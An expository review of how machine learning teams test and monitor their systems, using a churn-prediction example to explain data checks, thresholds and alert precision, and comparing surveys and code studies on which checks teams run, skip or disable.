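# Which Tests Machine Learning Teams Use, Skip and Disable

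## What testing a machine learning system involves

In machine learning, a program works out its rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them by hand. The resulting set of rules is called a model, and an ML system is any software with at least one model in it, such as a spam filter or a translation service. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines testing such a system as looking for differences between what it does and what it ought to do. The faults can be in the code, as in ordinary software, but also in the data the model learned from or in the library of ready-made algorithms the system uses.

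Software-engineering researchers want to know which checks teams run, which they skip or disable, and why. The question now also matters for AI-produced research, in which AI systems run experiments, analyze the results and write whole papers with little human help. Somebody has to decide which checks to run on that work.

### One model, from data to use

Suppose a music-streaming company wants to know which subscribers are about to leave, or "churn". It has a table listing each subscriber's plan, price, days since last login and whether the plan renews automatically, along with past records of who renewed and who didn't. A training program searches those records for patterns that distinguish subscribers who left from those who stayed. The resulting model scores each current subscriber's risk of leaving from 0 to 1. Every Monday, staff get a list of the subscribers with the highest scores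 and offer them a discount.

Testing a machine learning system starts with data checks, which are automated tests of the data entering a model. Most are simple, and programmers often write them straight into a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. *Characterizing Feedback Statements in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2026) catalogues such checks, such as those confirming that a required column is in the right position, that an index has no duplicates, or that no values are missing before a step that cannot handle gaps. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, also describes checks that a field holds whole numbers or that a text follows a set format.

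Simple checks can miss bad data. In *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, Colyer retells an outage at Google in which an upstream program began to fail on part of the data and returned its error code, −1, instead of the real value. The field accepted whole numbers, so the errors looked normal. They entered the next round of training data, and the model learned to predict from them. If the streaming company's "days since last login" field filled up with −1, a type check would pass it, and the team would catch the error only if someone had thought to write a check that forbids negative numbers.

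A model check tests the model's behaviour after training. Before training, the company sets aside the records of some subscribers, then compares the model's predictions for them with what they did. The comparison is only fair if the model was not trained on their records, so some programmers add a check that no record appears in both sets. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for developers, recommends two comparisons before release, one with the previous version of the model and one with a fixed threshold. They catch different faults. A model that loses half a point of accuracy with every release will look acceptable beside its predecessor each time, and only the fixed threshold will eventually catch the decline. A model check can also test one subgroup, such as subscribers who renew by hand. A smoke test is much less demanding. It trains the model on, say, a few dozen rows and mainly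 confirms that the code runs to the end, so a model that predicts nonsense would pass.

Once the Monday list is in use, the company needs monitoring, or repeated checks on the model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot replace monitoring, partly because old data seldom represent future data fully and a test on stored records will not reveal that live data are arriving late or going missing. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* distinguishes skew, where live data differ from the training data, from drift, where live data change over time. A new student plan could cause both. An alert is a message telling a person that a check has failed.

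Monitoring does not immediately show the company whether the predictions were right. In *How Early Is Early Enough?*, Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use records from the streaming service KKBox and count subscribers as churned if they have not renewed within 30 days of their plan's expiry. If a plan expires on 31 March, a prediction made on 1 March can't be checked until 30 April. Retail customers have no contract to cancel, so a retailer has to choose how long they must go without a purchase before they count as churned. *ChurnNet* (2026) mentions three, six or twelve months. Until that time has passed, the company can see that its inputs have changed or that the model has begun to flag twice as many people, but not whether the model has got worse.

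### Why a model test needs a threshold

Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, contrasts problems like churn prediction with a function that returns the date after a given date. The calendar determines the function's correct output for every input. Given 28 February 2028, it must return 29 February. If it returns 1 March, it has a bug and would be unacceptable even if it got 99% of dates right.

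No such specification exists for churn. People use machine learning precisely where they cannot write the rules down, and they accept in advance that some predictions will be wrong. A subscriber who leaves after a low score is no reason to throw the model away. What the team can measure is the share of predictions that were right on the set-aside records:

accuracy = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

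Evaluating a model on test data gives a score, but the test can pass or fail only after someone decides how high the score must be. Kästner points out that 99% may be excellent for a cancer prognosis and terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions, while 10% can be good enough in drug discovery, where users will look through many wrong suggestions to find a right one. The required score depends on the consequences of mistakes, which are not in the test data.

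A model's accuracy also depends on how common the outcome it predicts is. In the group of KKBox subscribers that Han and colleagues study most closely, 1.55% of those on automatic renewal left, against 25.9% of those who renewed by hand. A model that predicts that nobody ever leaves would be right 98.45% of the time for the first group and about 74% for the second. A team that required 90% accuracy would accept this model for the first group and reject it for the second, even though it finds no leavers in either.

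Chance also affects whether a model passes. If a model's true accuracy is 90% and the team measures it on 1,000 subscribers, the measured figure will usually fall between 88% and 92%. A test that requires at least 90% would therefore reject the model about half the time.

Some data checks have a definite answer, such as whether a column is present. Others, such as checks for missing values or drift, need someone to choose a limit. Colyer describes how Google chose to measure drift in its own data, by the largest change in the share of any single value. Suppose that 70% of the streaming company's subscribers paid by card last month and 73% do now. A limit of one percentage point would trigger an alert, but a limit of five would not. When the date function fails its test, the programmer can start looking for the bug, but an engineer who gets a drift alert first has to find out whether anything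 is wrong or the limit is just too tight.

### Right and wrong alerts

Six terms describe how well a check does this job. For the examples in the table, suppose a data check inspects one file of subscriber records every night for a year. Ten of the 365 files are broken. The check raises 20 alerts, eight of them for broken files.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | An alert raised when nothing is wrong that needs action | Listening hours jump because of a public holiday, and the check raises an alert |
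| Precision | The share of alerts that point to a real problem | 8 of 20 alerts, or 40% |
| Recall | The share of real problems that raise an alert | 8 of 10 broken files, or 80% |
| Base rate | The share of all checked items that have a real problem | 10 of 365 files, or about 3% |
| Ground truth | The known correct answer with which an output can be compared | The record of whether a subscriber renewed |
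| Test oracle | Whatever decides if a test's output is correct | The renewal record, or a rule that no score may exceed 1 |

In the holiday example, the check correctly detected that the numbers had changed. The alert counts as false because nobody needed to do anything, and two engineers may disagree about that. Any reported precision therefore depends on someone's judgement of which alerts needed action.

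Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on alerts for ordinary web services, gives the example of a service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. One rule sends an alert whenever more than 0.1% of requests have failed in the last ten minutes. It catches every problem that threatens the target, but it could send 144 alerts a day, and staff could ignore them all and still meet the target. Another rule waits until the fault has lasted an hour. Its alerts are more likely to indicate a real threat to the target, but it would never send one for a service that went down completely for five minutes in every ten. When real problems are rare (a low base rate), even a good check can produce mostly false alarms.

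The same terms apply to the model's own output, with a flagged customer as the alert. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) starts with a business customer that the system flagged as shrinking when its spending was at an all-time high. The flag took up an account manager's time that a customer in real decline needed. The error came from the training labels, which compared each customer's next six months with the previous six. For example, a garden centre might spend $12,000 every spring and summer and $6,000 every autumn and winter. At the end of August, the comparison shows a fall by half, so the label is "declining", although nothing about the customer has changed. A comparison with the same months a year earlier shows no fall. The labels a team treats as ground truth may therefore depend on how they were constructed, and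 have errors of their own.

Acting on a prediction also obscures the ground truth. If the streaming company offers a discount to a flagged subscriber who then stays, it cannot tell from its records whether the discount worked or the flag was wrong.

A test oracle is a broader idea, covering anything that can determine whether an output is correct. The calendar is the oracle for the date function. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the oracle problem as the situation in which verifying a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible. Churn scores have this problem until the renewal date has passed. Two methods can partly substitute for an oracle, though neither can determine the right score. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes pseudo-oracles, where testers feed the same input to several systems built for the same purpose and treat disagreement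 as a sign of error. A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For instance, giving a subscriber a new account number should not change the churn score.

### Four kinds of evidence

A researcher who wants to know whether companies like this one check their data for missing values can find out in four common ways. ACM SIGSOFT's *Empirical Standards* (2020), a set of guidelines from the software-engineering group of a large computing society, treats these as separate methods.

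A researcher can survey many people and report the percentage who say they run a given check. That percentage depends on who chose to answer, and a "yes" may mean anything from a test that runs every night to a quick look at a spreadsheet months ago.

Interviews can reveal why teams use or skip a test. An engineer can say that a check exists but nobody trusts it, and the researcher can ask why. But a sample of a dozen or so people is too small to estimate what share of the industry runs the check, even if seven of them do.

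A third way is repository mining, which means studying what developers do by analysing the code in their projects. *TestMiner* (Hora, Rojas and Robbes, 2026) presents a tool that extracts a project's test statistics, where its tests sit, how they change between releases and which testing libraries it depends on. This evidence shows what people wrote, without distortion from memory or politeness. It cannot show that anyone read a test's result, and it leaves out checks that a team set up in the menus of a monitoring product. Most of this research also uses public code, and the streaming company's code is private.

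The last source is a report on a deployed system, often written by the people who built it. Such a report can show how many alerts there were and what staff did about them, which none of the other methods does well. It covers only one system, and the builders, who have access to the logs, also have some reason to present their work favorably.

In *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write that researchers can either study one or a few teams in depth, with findings that may not hold elsewhere, or talk to many teams in less depth. Their own review favors breadth and leaves out studies of single teams. A claim is better supported when a survey and a deployment report agree on it, because the two methods are prone to different errors.

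### Never adopted, skipped, switched off

If no check for missing values ran last night, the team may never have written one. It may also have skipped an existing check this time because a release was due on Friday, or turned the check off after six months of weekly false alarms.

Studies often merge these cases. In their summary, Nahar and colleagues describe testing whole systems as "often neglected" and monitoring models in use as "often not done", and either phrase would apply to all three teams. If a survey asked "Do you check for missing values?", the first and third teams would answer "no", and the second might well answer "yes".

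This difference matters when explaining why checks go missing. A team that never ran a check cannot have been put off by its false alarms, unless it heard about them from others. A team that turned a check off had already done the work of writing it, so that work cannot explain the decision, but the work of keeping the check up to date can. A team under deadline pressure may have no complaint about the check.

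Some kinds of evidence distinguish the three cases better than others. An interviewer can ask a team which case applies. A code repository's history shows when someone deleted a test or marked it not to run, but it doesn't show when a team leaves the code alone and sends its alerts to a folder that nobody opens. Deployment reports follow teams that adopted a system, so they can describe skipping and disabling in detail but contain little about teams that never adopted one.

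## How many teams say they run each check

*The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck, Cai and three other Google engineers, lists 28 tests for an ML system, in four groups of seven, and reports how 36 Google teams did on them. The data tests cover the model's inputs, called features, and the code that computes them. One is whether the team has written down the values it expects in each column, in a form that a program can check. The model tests include checking whether a much simpler model would do just as well. The infrastructure tests cover the steps from raw data to live prediction, and the monitoring tests cover the system in use. Some items are working habits more than tests, such as being able to add a new feature quickly.

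A team earns half a point for a test it runs by hand, provided it documents the result and passes it on. It earns a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals:

ML Test Score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

Suppose the streaming company gets 4 points for data, 3 for its model, 2.5 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring, because someone circulates a monthly note on the model's accuracy. Its overall score is the lowest of the four, 0.5 out of a possible 7, and Breck and colleagues warn of serious holes in reliability at that level. A score above 5 counts as exceptional. If the company automated another data test, its overall score would still be 0.5. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they consider all four groups important, but they concede that it hides some of the engineers' work.

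No test was in use at more than 80% of the teams, which means at most 28 of the 36. On most tests, at least half the teams scored above zero. Breck and colleagues chart the average score for each test. They give no averages for the four groups in the text, but they single out three tests.

Few teams had an integration test, which runs the whole process from raw data to working model. Those that did often left out the training stage, partly because they trained their models with improvised scripts and manual steps. Even fewer tested for the kind of skew that occurs when the training code and the live code compute the same feature differently. The streaming company might count "days since last login" from midnight in its training data but from the current hour in its live system, so the model would receive different numbers for the same subscriber. This skew had caused problems for many Google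 teams, and Breck and colleagues call the test for it perhaps the most important and least implemented of all.

The third test, canarying, was common. It means giving a new model a small share of live traffic before everyone gets it. Teams usually did this because their release software made it easy. One team without such software had tried it once and found it so painful that they said they would never do it again. At Google, a test's convenience seems to have mattered more than the damage it could prevent, although Breck and colleagues base this on conversations, not a count.

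Interviewers scored the teams in structured interviews, and their follow-up questions changed some answers. One team working on speech said its system could not be biased because it handled only sound waves. When the interviewers asked whether it worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it should look into this. A questionnaire would have recorded only the first answer. Another team discovered that it had a thousand-line file of feature code with no tests. Several teams had assumed that a larger team upstream or downstream would notice any problem.

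These figures are nine years old and come from one company with unusual resources. The interviews were part of a programme to help engineers improve their testing, so the teams interviewed may not be typical even of Google.

### Common and rare practices outside Google

For *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), Serban, van der Blom and colleagues asked people at many organizations about 29 practices and analysed 313 complete responses. They took the practices from published advice, including Google's list. Respondents said whether their team followed each practice "not at all", "partially", "mostly" or "completely".

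The reported share of teams that run a check depends heavily on which answers are counted. For sanity checks on data from outside sources, 9.6% of respondents answered "completely", 34.0% answered at least "mostly" and 65.9% at least "partially". Serban and colleagues used all three cut-offs, ranking the 29 practices on each percentage and then ordering them by the average of their three ranks.

Teams most often reported expressing the training objective as a measurable quantity and making sure the whole team knows the objective. Removing unused features and giving each feature an owner were the least reported practices. The practices closest to testing were spread out in between.

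| Practice | Rank out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Measuring the model's quality continuously during development | 4 |
| Monitoring models in use | 12 |
| Checking for skew between models | 17 |
| Checking that input data are complete, balanced and well distributed | 18 |
| Sanity checks on external data | 22 |
| Testing the code that computes features | 23 |
| Automated regression tests, which repeat old tests after each change to the code | 27 |

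Teams were far more likely to measure their models than to check their data or code. One likely reason is that they can't choose between two models without measuring them, but they can train a model on data that nobody has checked.

The rarer checks also tended to occur together. Teams that tested their feature code were more likely to run regression tests (a rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and teams that monitored live models were more likely to log their predictions (0.51). Some teams will therefore have lacked several of these checks at once.

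Larger teams reported following more of the practices. Serban and colleagues suggest that larger teams can divide the work better or have members from more varied backgrounds. A larger team may also simply be more likely to have at least one person who runs a given check. Adoption also rose with experience, but "partially" and "not at all" answers became slightly more common again among teams with more than five years of machine learning experience, perhaps because people who started early had not heard of newer practices. Technology companies and North American respondents also reported higher adoption. Serban and colleagues compare one such factor at a time, so larger teams might report higher adoption because of the kind of company they work in rather than their size.

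The respondents probably knew more about good practice than most practitioners. The researchers sent the survey to their own contacts and to the people who had written the advice, and asked them to pass it on. They also advertised it on social media and to machine learning meetup groups.

Two follow-up studies extend the list to practices meant to make ML systems trustworthy. *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications* (2021) adds 14 such practices and reports that their adoption is relatively low, and lowest for securing a system's ML components. *The State of Software Engineering Practices for Machine Learning* again finds that adoption is higher in larger and more experienced teams, and that teams neglect the practices concerned with trust.

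None of this shows whether ML teams test less than other programmers do. Wan, Xia and colleagues came closer to answering that question in *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?* (2019), which surveyed both groups. They interviewed 14 developers at three companies in Hangzhou, China, drew 80 statements about ML work from the interviews, and used focus groups to cut the list to 31. Then 342 people in 26 countries rated how far they agreed with each statement about their own software. Of these, 98 built ML software and the other 244 served as the comparison group.

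The ML respondents agreed more than the other group that collecting test data is laborious, and less that good test results guarantee good performance in production. Both differences were small. Wan and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random ML respondent gave a higher rating than a random respondent from the other group, minus the chance of the reverse. It ranges from −1 to 1, and was 0.27 for the first statement and −0.23 for the second.

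Interviewees said that ML developers used automated testing tools less than other programmers, but in the survey the ML respondents were more likely to say that they used them (0.26). The make-up of the ML group may explain this difference. It included 39 people who built frameworks and libraries for other programmers, and they agreed much more strongly that they used these tools than the 59 who built applications (0.48). A library is in many ways ordinary software, with functions that have right answers. The streaming company's churn model is an application, so the overall result is weak evidence about teams like that one.

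Interviewees also thought that ML test results were harder to reproduce, but the survey found no significant difference in reproducibility. Wan and colleagues told respondents that the study was about whether machine learning changes software development, which they acknowledge may have led people to exaggerate differences. Almost three quarters of the respondents lived in China.

### How many models anyone monitors

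*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries, conducted between January and April 2022. Respondents gave the share of their projects in production whose models were monitored. The average among the 161 who answered was 38.7%. About a third of them (32.7%) put the share below 20%, while 19.2% put it at 80% or more.

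The 39% figure appears to be an average over respondents, though Kalinowski and colleagues come close to treating it as the share of all models that are monitored. The two can differ widely. If one respondent monitors both of her two models and another monitors 10 out of 100, their average is 55%, but only 12 of the 102 models are monitored.

The figures are also less precise than they look. For the 32.7% in the lowest band, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.5% to 33.0%. With 161 answers, the usual calculation gives roughly 25% to 40%. Kalinowski and colleagues estimated their intervals by randomly resampling the answers 1,000 times, and the published interval is about as wide as the usual one divided by the square root of 1,000. It therefore seems to show how precisely they computed the average of the resamples, not how far their respondents might differ from practitioners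 in general. Even the wider interval assumes a random sample, but the researchers used a convenience sample, which they recruited by approaching partner companies and posting the link on social media. Of the 175 people who named their country, 72 were in Brazil and 31 in Turkey.

In a separate question about what they monitored, respondents could choose several answers. Of the 153 who replied, 62.8% monitored inputs and outputs, and 62.4% monitored outputs and the decisions based on them. Only 28.3% monitored explanations of the model's predictions, and 13.0% monitored fairness. None of the options was accuracy against the real outcome, so the survey doesn't show how many teams ever find out whether their live predictions were right. The monitoring problems respondents mentioned most often were having to build their own tools and choose suitable measures. About 71% said their organization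 had no MLOps practices (routines for automating the release, retraining and monitoring of models).

The overall figure is much higher in a newer survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), in which 77% of 91 practitioners in 11 countries said they monitored ML systems in production. Of all respondents, 47% used automated methods, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on users' feedback and 2% combined these.

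Monitoring did not necessarily double between the two surveys. Someone who monitors one model in ten would answer "yes" to Naveed and colleagues but fall in the lowest band for Kalinowski and colleagues. In the 2022 survey, 67% of those who answered monitored at least a fifth of their projects, and an unknown number of the rest monitored a few. The share who monitored any projects was therefore between 67% and 100%, so the later survey's 77% is consistent with no change since 2022.

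Naveed and colleagues also asked whether people had run into problems with live systems. About three quarters of those who monitored their systems had, compared with roughly half of those who did not. Monitoring may reveal problems that other teams miss, or teams may start monitoring after something goes wrong, but the survey cannot show which. Some respondents who monitored by hand said they could not find suitable automated tools, particularly for generative AI.

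The sample was again mixed. Most of the 91 came through LinkedIn and other social media, and 28 came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. More than three quarters lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States.

### Products built on language models

The older surveys mostly cover models that a team trains on its own data. Many teams now build on a language model that another company has trained, and recent surveys cover how they test what they build. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. They collected 306 survey responses and focused on the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems.

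Only 31 of the 86 answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% (23 systems) had people check the agent's output, 52% had a language model grade it and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could tick several methods, so the 74% includes every system for which people did any of the checking, although the paper's abstract says that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation. Pan and colleagues caution against treating their findings as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

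In 15 of the 20 case studies, the team had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with expected outputs. A benchmark is the nearest equivalent to the subscriber records that the streaming company sets aside for testing. The teams without one relied on user feedback, monitoring, and trials that gave different users different versions. Some teams that needed expert-labelled data had spent months collecting and labelling it.

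*AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products, all linked to one start-up accelerator. Three of them (11.1%) had structured test data with an automated process for running the evaluation. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and 17 reported low confidence because they lacked reliable ways to evaluate it. The sample is small, the companies are young, and the researchers used the results to argue for their own new benchmark. However, they invited 50 companies, so the response rate is known (54%), unlike that of a survey shared through an open link on social media.

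Another problem with recent online surveys is that a language model can fill them in. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) re-examines a survey of 128 professionals about their use of language models, and removes nine suspicious responses. Most percentages hardly changed. For example, the share with no formal training in language models went from 60.2% to 62.2%. The largest change was in the share who said they thought about language models "often", which fell from 42.2% to 38.7%. This means that eight of the nine removed responses had chosen that answer. A few fake responses will not overturn a result like 77% against 23%, but they could matter in a group of 31, and this kind of cleaning only catches the ones that look suspicious.

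### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

| Study | Year | Sample | Question asked | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breck and colleagues | 2017 | 36 teams at Google | Which of 28 tests does the team run, and does it run them by hand or automatically? | No test at more than 80% of teams; most at half or more |
| Wan and colleagues | 2019 | 14 interviews; 342 survey responses, 98 from ML developers | How far do you agree with 31 statements about your work? | ML developers find test data more laborious to collect and trust good test results less |
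| Serban and colleagues | 2020 | 313 members of ML teams | How fully does your team follow each of 29 practices? | Sanity checks on external data: 9.6% completely, 65.9% at least partially |
| Kalinowski and colleagues | 2024 (answers from 2022) | 188 practitioners, 25 countries | What share of your projects in production have monitored models? What do you monitor? | Average share 38.7%; inputs and outputs 62.8%, fairness 13.0% |
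| Naveed and colleagues | 2025 | 91 practitioners, 11 countries | Do you monitor ML systems in production? | 77% yes, 47% with automated methods |
| Pan and colleagues | 2025 | 86 deployed agents, 31 with answers on evaluation; 20 case studies | How do you evaluate your agent? | 74% human checking; 15 of 20 case studies without a benchmark |
| *AlphaEval* | 2026 | 27 start-up companies | How do you evaluate your product? | 11.1% with test data and automated evaluation |

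Depending on the study, the same monitoring habit can count as anything from no adoption to full adoption. Suppose the streaming company has four models in use and monitors only the one for churn. Every Monday an analyst looks at a chart of that model's scores and tells colleagues only if something seems odd. Breck and colleagues would give this no points because nobody documents the result. Serban and colleagues would probably record "partially". Kalinowski and colleagues would record 25%, since one of the four models is monitored, and Naveed and colleagues would record "yes".

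An average across the studies would therefore have no clear meaning, even with larger samples. Combining the 38.7% from 161 people with the 77% from 91 people, weighted by the number of answers, would give about 53%, which is neither the share of models that anyone monitors nor the share of people who monitor them. The units also differ. Breck and colleagues count teams, *AlphaEval* counts companies, and Serban and colleagues count individuals describing their teams, so two of those individuals could be describing the same team.

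Comparisons within a single survey are safer, because the same people answered on the same scale. A similar order across different surveys is better evidence than any single percentage. The clearest case is fairness, which was the least monitored of the four named aspects in the 2022 survey. Enforcing fairness and privacy came 21st of 29 in Serban and colleagues' ranking, and Naveed and colleagues found that few respondents monitored fairness, although many called it a priority. Respondents trying to look good would overstate their attention to fairness, so that motive is unlikely to explain the low figures.

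The surveys give much less information about why a check is missing, because the answer "not at all" covers both teams that never had the check and teams that switched it off. They also rely on self-reports, though Pan and colleagues have begun to audit deployed systems directly.

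## What teams' code shows about their tests

Public code offers a partial check on survey answers. Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, searched 2,928 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each project used at least one of three common ML libraries and had at least 5,000 lines of code and 100 stars (users' bookmarks). Only 954 (33%) contained a unit test, an automated test of one small part of a program, such as a single function.

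In those 954 projects, the tests covered a median of 6% of functions, counting only functions that a test calls directly. Across all 2,928 projects the median would be zero, since two thirds had no unit tests. If the streaming company had a test that called its training function, and that function called 20 others, all 21 would run but only the training function would count as covered.

Programmers usually measure coverage as the share of lines that run during the tests, including lines the tests reach only indirectly, through other functions. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) cites much higher figures from its authors' earlier research, with coverage of 83% for medium-sized ML projects and 94% for comparable projects without ML. The projects in that research used continuous integration, which runs tests automatically after each change, so their developers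 had already committed to testing. The 83% therefore doesn't contradict the 6%. The difference between 83% and 94% suggests that ML projects test somewhat less of their code than other projects do.

The 33% is also uncertain. Sens and colleagues looked for tests that use unittest, Python's built-in testing framework, and may have missed projects that use pytest, a popular alternative. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used a looser rule on 9,129 deep learning projects, probably mostly research code because they came from a website that links papers to their code. It counted a project as tested if any Python file had "test" in its name or path, and still found that 68% had no unit tests. This rule probably counts too many projects as tested, because ML programmers often name a script "test" when it measures a model's accuracy on test data. The two rules probably err in opposite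 directions, which makes a figure of around a third more believable for public projects.

Sens and colleagues found code for evaluating a model in 94% of the projects they studied. Serban and colleagues' survey showed a similar imbalance, with teams far more likely to measure their models than to test their code.

### What the tests check

In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues looked at what such tests do and then surveyed practitioners about the same techniques. They began with 398 GitHub projects that train their own models, each with at least 100 stars, 100 commits and some activity since May 2020.

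They then separated tests of ML behaviour from tests of other software features, such as menus. They scored each Python file from 0 to 9 based on its location, name and contents, with up to three points for words such as "accuracy" or "loss", and kept the 5,429 files that scored at least 4. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each of these files and review its own answer up to three times. It classified 2,018 of them as ML tests.

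The researchers had classified 376 files by hand and found 48 ML tests among them. Filtering by score left 42 of the 48, and the language model accepted 34 of those 42, along with 15 files that were not ML tests. At these rates, the procedure misses about three in ten ML tests, and about three in ten of the files it keeps are not ML tests.

The 2,018 files came from only 146 of the 398 projects. Cannavale and colleagues don't explain why, but their procedure drops any project with no file that passes both filters. Some of the other 252 projects may have had tests in notebooks or under unusual names. The filters could also easily miss a project with a single ML test, but are unlikely to miss one with 20. Most of the 252 probably had few or no automated tests of their models. The 146 make up 37% of the projects, close to the share with unit tests in the two larger studies.

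A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled each file with its main testing strategy. The table lists the most common strategies and two rare ones, with an invented example of each for the churn model.

| Main strategy | Files | Share | Example for the churn model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | 933 | 46.2% | Train on a few dozen rows and confirm that the code runs |
| Rule-based check | 369 | 18.3% | Compare new scores with a stored file of expected scores |
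| Black-box test | 210 | 10.4% | Enter subscriber records and check the scores, ignoring how the model computes them |
| Domain-specific test | 174 | 8.6% | Try a case that staff know is difficult, such as a student who cancels every summer |
| White-box test | 152 | 7.5% | Inspect the numbers inside the model after training |
| Metamorphic test | 67 | 3.3% | Change the account number and check that the score stays the same |
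| Fuzz test | 4 | 0.2% | Enter random records and look for crashes |
| Adversarial test | 1 | Under 0.1% | Search for a tiny change to a record that hides a likely leaver |

The model labelled another 81 files as either unclassifiable or not tests. It found no examples of three techniques from the research literature, including neuron coverage, which measures how much of a neural network a set of tests activates.

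The paper's example of a smoke test comes from DeepChem, a library used in drug discovery. The test trains a model on a small dataset, scores it on the same data, and requires a score of at least 0.9. Random guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. This is stricter than checking that the code runs, because a model that had learned nothing would fail. But a model can pass by memorizing its training data, so passing is weak evidence that it would predict well on new molecules. The 46.2% therefore includes both tests that would catch a broken training procedure and tests that catch only crashes, and the paper doesn't separate them.

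For rule-based checks, the paper describes a test in the Catalyst library that confirms that a component updates a model's weights, the numbers the model learns, according to a set formula. The language model classified this test as a rule-based check, but the researchers had classified it as a white-box test because it reads the weights directly. A test in another project, MT-DNN, also fits the paper's definition of a rule-based check. It runs an entire script and compares the resulting file with a stored "golden" copy.

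The metamorphic example comes from GluonNLP, a natural language processing library. Its developers run a model on an input, then run it again with the input's rows and columns swapped. They swap the second output back and require it to match the first. They wrote the test with a general-purpose numerical library, so a metamorphic test doesn't need a specialized tool.

In two further examples, developers test a model without knowing the right answer for real data. CausalML, a library for estimating the effect of an action such as offering a discount, has a test that generates artificial data with a known effect and checks that the estimate is close to it. A test in an image-sharpening project checks that a model's weights change after one training step. The paper gives no example of a black-box or domain-specific test.

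Most of these tests check the tools for building models. The streaming company would benefit from them if it used the same libraries, but they would not show whether its churn model works for subscribers who renew by hand.

### A closer reading of 11 projects

*An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) classified by hand a sample of 1,588 test cases from 11 popular projects, including a self-driving platform, a speech recognizer and DeepChem. Each test could have several labels. About a quarter of the test cases checked how the software handles errors and invalid input. About 17% accepted any answer within a set distance of the expected one, since the results of training and decimal arithmetic can vary slightly between runs.

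They identified 17 properties that the tests check, but more than half of the tests checked only the most common fifth of these, chiefly correctness and consistency. Only five projects tested security and privacy. Three had regression tests, which fits the low place of these tests in Serban and colleagues' ranking, near the bottom.

Fairness tests were also uncommon, and the reported figures probably overstate them. DeepChem has the highest share, with 6.3% of its tests under "bias and fairness". But Openja and colleagues included tests for overfitting (learning the training data too closely to do well on new data) in this category, because researchers call a learning method's built-in assumptions "inductive bias". These tests don't check whether a model treats groups of people fairly. Without them, the study would more strongly support the surveys in which few people monitored fairness.

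Openja and colleagues also report that 89% of the projects had tests that print a result instead of reporting a pass or failure. (That is eight out of nine, and the paper sometimes gives nine as its number of projects.) Such a test helps only if someone reads the output and recognizes a bad result.

These projects probably test more than most. Openja and colleagues started with the 500 most-starred ML projects in their search and kept only those with at least five test files. Wang and colleagues found that projects with unit tests tend to be more popular.

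### Why the survey and the code disagree

In August 2025, Cannavale and colleagues recruited practitioners through Prolific. They screened out 170 people who lacked experience with ML or knowledge of ML testing. Another 131 completed the survey, but the researchers removed 31, mostly for failing attention checks. Half of the remaining 100 were developers, 64 worked in industry, and 47 had at most two years' experience with ML systems.

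Of these 100 people, 84 said they used smoke tests, 75 said they used metamorphic tests and 59 said they used adversarial tests. In the code, 14 times as many files used mainly smoke tests as used mainly metamorphic tests, and only one used mainly adversarial tests.

Part of the gap comes from counting "rarely" as use. The questionnaire defined "rarely" as about once a month. Excluding the 23 people who chose it for metamorphic tests leaves 52, more than half of respondents, who used these tests at least once a week. Excluding the 30 who chose it for adversarial tests leaves 29, about half the original count.

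The survey also counts people, while the code study counts files. If every team had 20 test files and one of them was mainly metamorphic, all the teams would use metamorphic tests, but only 5% of their files would be mainly metamorphic. A better comparison would use the share of projects with at least one such test. The paper doesn't report this share, but the 67 metamorphic files can come from at most 67 projects, which would be 46% of the 146 projects with ML test files, or 17% of all 398. The single adversarial file can come from only one project, so the difference in units explains little of the gap for adversarial tests.

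Giving each file one label may hide some tests. A file with ten smoke tests and one metamorphic test could count only as a smoke test, although the researchers told the language model to choose the more specific label when several applied. Only one file got the adversarial label, but the code contained 43 imports of TextAttack, a library for attacking language-processing models. These imports may come from very few files, since the same count gives 18,058 imports of NumPy in 2,018 files, or about nine per file.

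The labels are uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 35 files and chose the same strategy as the language model for 17. They regard the other 18 as reasonable differences of interpretation, and argue that errors in single files would not change the overall pattern. Because they agreed with the model on fewer than half the files, small differences in the table, such as that between black-box and domain-specific tests, mean little. The low figure for metamorphic tests is harder to explain by labelling errors, because the model would have to have missed more than 430 mainly metamorphic files for these to make up a quarter of the total.

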